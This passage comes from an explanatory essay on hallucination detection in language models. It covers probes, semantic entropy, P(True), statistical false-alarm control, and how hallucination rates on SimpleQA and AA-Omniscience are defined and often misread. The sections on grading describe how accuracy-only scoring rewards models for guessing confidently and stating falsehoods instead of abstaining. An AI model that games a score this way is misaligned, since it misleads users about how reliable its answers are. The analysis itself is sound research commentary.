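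Researchers sometimes make errors common on purpose. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) withheld the passages that come with some of their questions, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. If a model makes fewer mistakes in use than in such an experiment, a larger share of the answers flagged as errors will probably be correct, even if the detector's AUROC is the same.

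Mixing datasets can also inflate a detector's AUROC. For example, a test might contain equal numbers of hard questions, of which the model gets 90% wrong, and easy ones, of which it gets 10% wrong. A detector that gives every hard question 0.8 and every easy one 0.3 has an AUROC of 0.5 within either set, no better than chance, but 0.90 on the mixture. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a milder case on RAGTruth, which combines outputs from several models and tasks with different hallucination rates. Its probe scores 0.859 when averaged over tasks and 0.894 when all the data are pooled.

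### Token probabilities

The detectors that need the least computation use the probabilities that the model computed while writing its answer. Snyder and colleagues give two examples from Falcon-40B. When asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, the model wrongly answered Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace, and it spread its probability over many possible first tokens. When it correctly placed the town of Sliema on Malta, it concentrated its probability on very few.

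A longer answer has many tokens, so a detector has to combine their probabilities. Suppose a model writes "The winner was Haruki Murakami" and gives each of the first three words a probability of 0.95, "Haruki" a probability of 0.40, and "Murakami" a probability of 0.99. The mean is 0.85, which looks confident. The minimum is 0.40, the probability of "Haruki", which is the word that decided whether the answer was right.

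Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on one answer but divide it among the wordings "Fosse", "Jon Fosse" and "It was Fosse".

### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues gave the model a prompt that repeats the question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. They call the probability that the model gives to "(A)" P(True), and a detector can use $1 - \text{P(True)}$ as its score.

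They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, story completion and programming. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50%. Adding 20 examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

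Showing the model several of its other answers before asking about one of them improved results on short answers, but less so on programs and long solutions. In an example about the third US president, the prompt lists Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and ends with the question of whether Monroe is right.

A model's reply can depend on the wording of the question. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly identified a brown, fibrous type of coal as lignite, but when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", it replied that it did not know.

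Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, asked models to judge whether whole sentences were true. The model first paraphrased a true sentence, then changed one detail to make it false, for example by changing the musician Paul Mounsey's country from Scotland to Ireland. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged only 21.9% of its false sentences when it answered immediately, but 58.2% when it first reasoned step by step. With reasoning, 83.8% of the sentences it flagged were false. However, half of all the sentences were false, and the figures imply that it flagged about 11% of the true ones. At the same rates, if only 5% of the sentences had been false, about 21% of those it flagged would have been false.

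These were also falsehoods written on request. When Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the false detail and had the model fill the gap, it chose the same falsehood in 3.17% of cases. That is above the 0.775% expected by chance, but it suggests that the model would not have made most of these mistakes by itself.

### Agreement between samples

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when asked again. Farquhar and colleagues turn this into a score called semantic entropy. They sample ten answers to a question at temperature 1 and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. In the simplest version, the probability of each meaning is its share of the samples, and the score is

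$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$.

Suppose that ten answers to our Nobel question name Murakami seven times, Fosse twice and Annie Ernaux once. Then

$$\text{SE} = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the method misses errors that the model repeats every time.

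Every answer to a question gets the same score. In our example, "Murakami" and "Fosse" both get 0.80, whereas P(True) could score them differently. The program can also group answers incorrectly. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five datasets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for an entropy that treats different wordings as different answers, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, while semantic entropy needs no labelled training data.

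"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" aims to detect "confabulations", which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. But it computed AUROC for whether an answer was incorrect, so the model's consistent errors counted against the method. The paper calls its results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is plausible, but correctness labels can't confirm it because they don't show which errors were arbitrary.

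The study also measured how much more accurate the model's answers would be if it declined the questions with the highest scores. In our earlier example of five answers, the model is right 40% of the time. If it answers only the three questions with the lowest scores, this rises to 67%.

### Probes

A probe uses the activations at one layer of the network and one token, a list of numbers $h$. The usual kind computes

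$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training on answers with correctness labels sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The language model itself doesn't change.

Snyder and colleagues trained small classifiers on what the network computed just before it wrote the first word of its answer. On questions about places of birth, the classifiers for Falcon-40B reached an AUROC of 0.81 with attention scores and 0.76 with activations. Because the model has not yet written an answer to check, the classifier can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right.

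P(IK) is an estimate of the same kind, although Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model to produce it. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". A 52-billion-parameter model trained only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, scored 0.864 on new ones. It scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on maths word problems and 0.606 on story completion.

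The arithmetic result also shows that AUROC does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Training on several tasks, including arithmetic, raised AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.987, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, fell from 0.194 to 0.042. The first version had mostly ranked the questions correctly but given them poor probabilities.

Such a predictor might learn which questions are hard for any model instead of which ones its own model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions probably don't depend only on how hard the questions are.

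### Limiting false alarms

The methods above produce a score and leave the threshold to the user. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, choose it with a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the model is unlikely to hallucinate on a question, and the alternative is that it is likely to. The test needs a calibration set $\mathcal{C}$ of questions that the model answers correctly. For a new question with score $t$, it computes

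$$q = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \geq t}{1 + |\mathcal{C}|}.$$

If 19 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, then $q = 20/1000 = 0.02$. A small $q$ means few correctly answered questions look this suspicious.

The method does this for four scores, all of which measure agreement between samples, and sorts the four results from smallest to largest. It flags the question if, for any $j$, the $j$-th result is no larger than

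$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{4} 1/i} \cdot \frac{j}{4}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, the four thresholds are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Results of 0.020, 0.022, 0.20 and 0.50 would flag the question, because the second is below 0.024. Running four tests gives four chances of a false alarm, and the sum in the denominator compensates for this. With a large enough calibration set, the false alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ with high probability.

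Li, Magesh and Veeravalli adjusted the thresholds empirically to reach a false alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, the combined method detected 82% to 91% of the questions labelled as hallucinations on TriviaQA across four models, and 57% to 71% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. It wasn't always the best method, but it avoided the worst failures of the individual scores.

One of those failures shows that AUROC may be a poor guide to performance at a particular threshold. With Llama-2-13B, a score based on shared wording had an AUROC of 0.867 on TriviaQA but caught only about 30% of hallucinations at the 10% false alarm rate. Semantic entropy on CoQA had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.851, but caught 57%.

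The high figures need two qualifications. A question counted as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers resembled the reference, so the answers to those questions were consistent almost by definition. This favours detectors that measure consistency. The limit also applies only to the share of right answers that are flagged, not to the share of alarms that are false. If 5% of answers are wrong and the method catches 90% of them, about two thirds of its alarms are false.

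### The exact answer token

Orgad and colleagues asked which token a detector should use. They tested Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each in a basic version and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. The ten datasets included trivia, film casts, arithmetic, logical inference and film reviews. They let the models write freely, using greedy generation, whereas many earlier studies had steered models towards very short answers.

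In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues call such a word the exact answer. To find it, they used a program that searched the reply for the reference answer and, if it wasn't there, had a language model extract the short answer. They then trained a separate probe for each dataset, on up to 10,000 answers.

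These are some of the AUROCs on TriviaQA. A logit is a token's score before softmax turns it into a probability.

| Detector | Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-instruct | Llama3-8b | Llama3-8b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, whole reply | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Lowest token probability, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
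| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last token of the exact answer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROC rises from 0.60 with the mean logit to 0.85 with the probe at the exact answer. Much of this gain comes from the probe's position, since the same kind of probe scores only 0.71 at the end of the reply. A simpler detector, the lowest logit, also improves from 0.63 to 0.75 when it is taken over the exact answer instead of the whole reply.

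On trivia, the probe is clearly better only for the instruct models. For the two base models, the lowest token probability in the exact answer does just as well. This may be because later training distorts a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until they raised the temperature to 2.5.

Probes had a much larger advantage on WinoBias, the test of gender stereotypes. They scored 0.89 to 0.93 at the exact answer, while no method based on token probabilities or P(True) exceeded 0.65.

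### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

If a probe detected falsehood in general, one trained on trivia should also work on arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above chance (0.5), but for most pairs of datasets the probes did little or no better than a simple detector that needs no training, the lowest logit in the exact answer.

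Their scoring was also generous. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because a probe that is reliably backwards still contains some information. A user who didn't know it was backwards would mark incorrect answers as safe.

Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills. Trivia, questions that combine several facts, and film casts formed one group, and tests of common-sense reasoning formed another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness instead of a universal one. They couldn't explain every pattern, such as why probes transferred better from trivia to arithmetic than in reverse. It therefore makes sense to test a probe on the kind of question it will be used on.

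### Predicting the type of error

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question to see how the errors varied. When they asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct's answer was Caerleon 29 times and the correct one, Blaenavon, once. When they asked who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, its answers included more than twenty different people, and the correct one, Frederick Forsyth, appeared once.

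They trained further probes to predict such patterns from the activations behind a single greedy answer. Questions that produced many different answers were easy to recognise, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. Questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time were much harder, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67.

In a last experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the error-detecting probe to choose among the 30 answers. For Mistral-7b-instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question, including those with many competing answers. It made little difference where the model was already mostly right. They take this as evidence that a model can encode which answer is correct and still give a wrong one. They present the procedure as a way to study models, not to correct their errors.

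### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended probes to new settings, mostly still to predict correctness. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2025 studies that applied probes to long texts and predicted correctness from the question alone. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on trivia, maths and medical questions. Its method adds trainable vectors to the prompt, and it outperformed ordinary probes when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

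Probing a model requires access to its activations, which companies usually don't provide for closed models. *Grounding Probes* avoids this by passing the finished text through a second, open model and probing that one. This works for checking whether a text agrees with its source, but it can't show what information the original model had, because the second model receives only the text. The study also doesn't compare its probes with ones trained on the original model's activations, so we don't know how much performance is lost by using a second model.

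The newest results also raise the standard for probes. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, object that earlier studies compared probes with one simple detector at a time. Orgad and colleagues, for example, subtracted a single logit-based score when they tested transfer. Li, Ma and Wang instead combined everything available without activations: the question, the text and format of the answer, token probabilities and agreement between samples. They then measured how much adding a probe raised AUROC.

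The experiments used two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model read a description of a software weakness or a hacking technique and had to give its catalogue number. An answer counted as an error if it contained a number that did not exist. Adding the probe raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the comparison also included the full text of its reply.

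The probe by itself did better on the first task than on the multiple-choice questions. It added very little there, but the catalogue number alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left almost no room for improvement. Both tasks are about cybersecurity and both models are small, so the gains may be larger elsewhere. Still, a developer can't tell from a probe's high AUROC, such as the 0.85 on TriviaQA, how much the probe would add to signals that are easier to get.

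## The view that only a confidently wrong answer is a hallucination

A detector trained on correctness labels learns to treat "Haruki Murakami" and "Perhaps Haruki Murakami, but I am not sure" alike. If Murakami is the wrong answer, many researchers would call only the first response a hallucination. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI describes hallucinations as "instances where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true".

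The argument for this definition is that a flat answer, such as "Haruki Murakami", gives the reader no reason to check it or look elsewhere. A hedge, meaning any wording that warns that the answer may be wrong, gives the reader a reason to check, and "I don't know" sends the reader to another source. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. How much worse a wrong answer is than no answer depends on the subject. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

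People also judge each other this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* describes guessing on multiple-choice tests at school, which seemed normal, and watching a classmate bluff through a whole presentation, which was embarrassing. The bluffing was worse because the audience expected the speaker to know the subject.

### Wording and probability

"Confident" can describe either an answer's wording or the probability that the model gives it, and the two often come apart.

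One way to judge an answer's confidence is by its wording. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, DeepSeek began its wrong answer with "Of course!". ChatGPT wrote that the letters can stand for different things depending on context, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. That sounds more careful, but the caveat covers only the acronym's ambiguity, not the possibility that the model made the phrase up. Kalai and colleagues count both answers as confident, but a grader who only searched for cautious phrases might not.

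Confidence can also mean the probability a model assigns to its answer. If a model gives Murakami 8% and spreads the rest over dozens of other writers at less than 8% each, greedy generation still produces "Haruki Murakami", and nothing in the text shows how weak the guess was. Astral Codex Ten argues that hallucinations are typically guesses like this. Pretraining rewards a guess that has any chance of being right, so the model gives its best guess "while knowing that the chance it's right is very small".

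This can't be true of every falsehood that a model states flatly. In the tests by Orgad and colleagues, the wrong answer "Caerleon" came up in nearly every sample, so it had a high probability. The two kinds of error also need different remedies. A developer could train a model to say that its 8% guess is a guess, because the information is already in the model. That information is missing when the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time, so the model would need better knowledge or a way to look the answer up.

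The reader-based argument supports the definition based on wording, since readers see only the text. Most benchmarks record whether the model gave an answer at all, rather than the answer's wording or probability.

### Three rates with one name

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which a Mexican politician with a very long name was vice president. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Let $C$, $I$ and $A$ be the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, and call a question a "miss" if the model did not answer it correctly. Researchers and journalists have used the words "hallucination rate" or "error rate" for all of these:

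$$\text{overall error rate} = \frac{I}{C+I+A}$$

$$\text{error rate among attempts} = \frac{I}{C+I}$$

$$\text{error rate among misses} = \frac{I}{I+A}$$

OpenAI's post compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last three rows of this table follow from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Incorrect | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
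| Overall error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Error rate among attempts | 54% | 76% |
| Error rate among misses | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The post calls the overall error rate the "rate of hallucination".

The appropriate rate depends on what someone wants to know. The overall error rate gives the chance that a new question will get a wrong answer. For a user who already has an answer, the relevant figure is the error rate among attempts, which is over half even for the more cautious model. The error rate among misses shows how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to produce the right one. It is the closest of the three to a measure of bluffing, though it also counts wrong answers that the model's internal signals strongly supported.

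None of them counts hedges. If a model replies "Perhaps Haruki Murakami, but I am not sure", the grader must choose between "incorrect" and "not attempted", and neither fits well. OpenAI's definition requires confidence, but its rate includes every wrong answer that the grader doesn't mark "not attempted".

Other hallucination rates count individual claims rather than questions. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, for GPT-5 and earlier models, uses LongFact and FActScore, which check the claims in longer texts. The FActScore rates range from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models. They can't be compared with the 26% and 75% above, because a long answer may contain dozens of easy claims and one false one.

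### How readers misread AA-Omniscience

News coverage most often cites the error rate among misses, because the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes it for nearly every major model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark to test whether models recall facts and abstain when they don't know. The benchmark also has a net score from −100 to 100, which adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and ignores abstentions.

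Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all replies that are not correct, including partial answers. Readers often take it for the share of all answers that are wrong. DeepLearning.AI made this mistake in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, which defines the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". The same article gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, its correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142%. The model did not answer 46% of the questions correctly, and 88% of those replies were wrong answers, so about 40% of all its replies were wrong. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, which agrees with its net score of 13 because the published figures are rounded.

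The error is harder to notice when the rate is low. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, and that this is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore missed at most 55% of the questions, and at most 2.3% of its replies (4.2% of that 55%) were wrong.

Some outlets have explained the rate properly. After Gemini 3 Flash scored 91%, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* and VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* both warned readers not to take this as the share of all its answers that were false. The VICE article says that the model makes up an answer in 91% of the cases where it doesn't know one. That is much closer than the misreading, but a model that doesn't know an answer sometimes guesses right, and the calculation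 excludes those guesses because they count as correct.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gives enough figures for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's leading model in September 2026, to reconstruct the whole result. The model answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, so it missed 32.8%. It answered 72.6% of the misses wrongly, which is 23.8% of all questions. It declined 6.6%, and the remaining 2.4% were presumably partial answers. The same calculation for other models gives this table:

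| Model | Accuracy | Error rate among misses | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | about 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | about 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | about 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | about 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The calculation for Claude Fable 5.2 works backwards from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67, which was the highest on the leaderboard in late 2026. Its result isn't strictly comparable with the others because it is for a newer set of 3,000 questions, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were too easy for models.

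Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher published hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5 (72.6% against 58%) but gives a wrong answer to fewer questions. Compared with Claude Fable 5, it got about 1.8 percentage points more right and about 1.8 more wrong. Artificial Analysis reports that the two models' net scores are level, but Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is nine percentage points higher.

The choice of rate sometimes makes little difference. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes a fall in hallucination rate from 92% to 51% as hallucinating "half as much" as the previous model. Accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points, so the overall error rate must also have fallen by more than 40%. The company has also used the word differently. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, it wrote that all but three models were "more likely to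 hallucinate than provide a correct answer" to a difficult question. That compares wrong answers with right ones and leaves out abstentions, which the company's hallucination rate includes.

### A flaw in the error rate among misses

The error rate among misses can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. Its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it learned the answers to 5 of the questions it had declined and made no new mistakes, the rate would rise to 12/16, or 75%.

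This affects a major ranking, Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Our model would earn $0.10 \times 79 + 0.05 \times 43 \approx 10.0$ points before learning the five answers and $0.10 \times 84 + 0.05 \times 25 \approx 9.7$ afterwards, so learning them would lower its score.

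A model can also get a low hallucination rate while knowing little. On the late-2026 leaderboard, two Gemini models had the lowest rates, at about 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. OpenAI's post suggests why a small model might do well. A model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

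The net score avoids both problems. A new correct answer always raises it, and a model that declines everything gets zero.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Nature* that the usual way of grading models encourages confident errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where $p$ is about 1/365.

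"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, most of them from popular leaderboards. Only WildBench, which uses real conversations with users, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it may still favour guessing. Under its instructions, a grader gives 3 or 4 out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. The survey dates from mid-2025. The Intelligence Index has since given a 5% weight to avoiding hallucinations, which is a rather small move away from favouring guesses.

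Subtracting points for wrong answers is an old remedy from school exams. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3, and to 90% with a penalty of 9. A model with a 60% chance of being right about the Nobel Prize should answer when the penalty is 1, since its expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, but abstain when the penalty is 3, since its expected score would be $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$.

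Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty. They call a question "open rubric" if it comes with its scoring rules and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. The rules can penalize errors or reward abstaining. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" has the same effect as a penalty of 3, because in both cases guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

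Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much a prompt's instructions can affect the error rate. On the ordinary version of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. It then got 21.8% right, more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%. A hallucination rate therefore partly measures how a model interprets its instructions.

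### The experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a consistency check that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026 they ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With this technique, the model answers twice, then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it outputs the first, and otherwise it outputs "I don't know".

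With closed rubrics, the check removed many errors but also some correct answers. The article reports accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1, and subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers:

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
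| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, and its error rate fell by 30 points. Most users would probably welcome that trade-off, but GPT-5 would move down a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

With open rubrics, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30, with smaller gains for the other two. Stating the rules also helped without the check. At the same penalty, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22.

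Abstaining is pointless when the penalty is zero, so Kalai and colleagues changed the technique so that the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of declining. The resulting gain of one or two percentage points in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy. Open rubrics also aren't required to encourage the consistency check, because a penalty of 1 already favoured it when the models didn't know the rules. They add a test of whether a model can adjust to different stakes.

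On that test, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

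### Hedges that carry no information

If hallucination is defined by how an answer is worded, a developer could eliminate it by adding "but I may be wrong" to every answer. Users would learn nothing from this about which answers to check.

Partial hedging can be just as empty. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong:

| Answers that the model hedges | Flat wrong answers | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
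|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | no hedged answers | 40% |
| Half, at random | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| All | 0 | 40% | no unhedged answers |
| 30 wrong ones and 6 right ones | 10 | 83% | 16% |

Hedging at random halves the number of wrong answers stated with confidence, but a hedged answer is still as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one. A hedge helps the reader only in the last row. Anyone who defines hallucination by confidence therefore also has to measure whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, which requires the correctness labels that the broader definition uses.

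It is easier to measure how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. In the ordinary version of SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and got 37% right. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, it got 46% right, so it could have answered some of the questions it had declined. GPT-5-mini lost fewer correct answers. It had declined 63% of the questions, and guessing at nearly all of them added only 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. The additional correct answers may be worth the extra errors to someone brainstorming for a quiz, but would not be to a pharmacist checking a dose.

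### When stated confidence is wrong

A hedge is useful only if it reflects the model's real chance of being right, and models have often judged this poorly. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, also measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report calibration errors above 70% for most models, when no model had answered 30% of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 has since answered 59.1% correctly, so those figures may not describe the newest models well.

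Kalai and colleagues object to any use of calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error if its answers are all right, even though it never hallucinates. If its answers are all wrong, it has a perfect calibration error of zero, yet they write that it would hallucinate 100% of the time.

That second judgment is hard to reconcile with their description of hallucinations as confident falsehoods, since a model that reports 0% confidence in an answer is hardly stating it with confidence. Their practical reason is that some users ignore warnings, so it may be better to withhold such answers than to label them. This is a sensible policy for a product, but the reason for it weakens the case for excusing hedged errors, which assumes that readers notice the hedge and act on it.

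The definition also lacks a threshold. It leaves unclear, for example, whether an unhedged answer with a 60% chance of being right is too confident. Open rubrics settle this by stating the stakes, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely do so in real conversations. A developer has to guess how certain a user expects an unhedged sentence to be, and that surely differs between a film recommendation and a legal citation.

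I think the view is right that hedged and unhedged errors should be counted separately, since they affect readers differently. It works less well as a definition of what to measure, because published hallucination rates are mostly calculated as if every attempted answer were confident.

### Verdict on the Nobel replies

Reply A, which gives "Haruki Murakami" without hedging, is the standard case of a hallucination on this view. But if confidence means high internal probability, whether Reply A counts depends on the probability the model gave Murakami. At 95%, the model was confident and wrong, whereas a probability of 8% would mean the wording overstated the model's confidence.

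Reply B, "Perhaps Haruki Murakami, but I am not sure", is not a hallucination, as long as the model doesn't hedge every answer this way. This is the clearest difference from the view that counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. Reply C, "I don't know", is not a hallucination either, and it scores better than A under any penalty above zero.

Reply D, the lucky "Jon Fosse", is true, so it isn't a hallucination. But the model took the same risk as in A, and a critic could fairly ask why a lucky answer should be exempt if the fault lies in hiding uncertainty. Reply E repeats Murakami's name from a false document. It counts as a hallucination, even though the model had a source, because it states a falsehood without hedging and would mislead the reader.

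## The view that a hallucination is a claim without support

Reply E copies "Haruki Murakami" from a false document that came with the question. It counts as a hallucination whether the word means any wrong answer or only a confidently wrong one. Some researchers instead define a hallucination as a claim that lacks support in the material the model received or learned from. They would not count Reply E, even though it is false, because the document supports it, but they would count a true statement that had no such support.

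### True facts that the article lacks

A BBC article about the migrant crisis refers to "Mr Juncker". BART, a language model often used for summaries, expanded this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contains neither the title nor the first name, but both are correct, and they help a reader who doesn't know who Juncker is.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how common such additions are. They had BART summarise 800 randomly chosen BBC articles and extracted 2,838 details, such as names, places, dates and numbers, from the summaries. Annotators checked whether the article implied each detail. If it didn't, they looked for evidence elsewhere, for example on Wikipedia or Google.

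| Label | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 68% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 16% |
| Unsupported and false, or no evidence either way | 421 | 15% |
| Misuses something from the article | 55 | 2% |

Slightly more than half of the added details (441 of 862) were true. Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of the additions in their systems' summaries were false. The difference is probably due to both a better system and a different way of counting, since Cao and colleagues judged single names and numbers.

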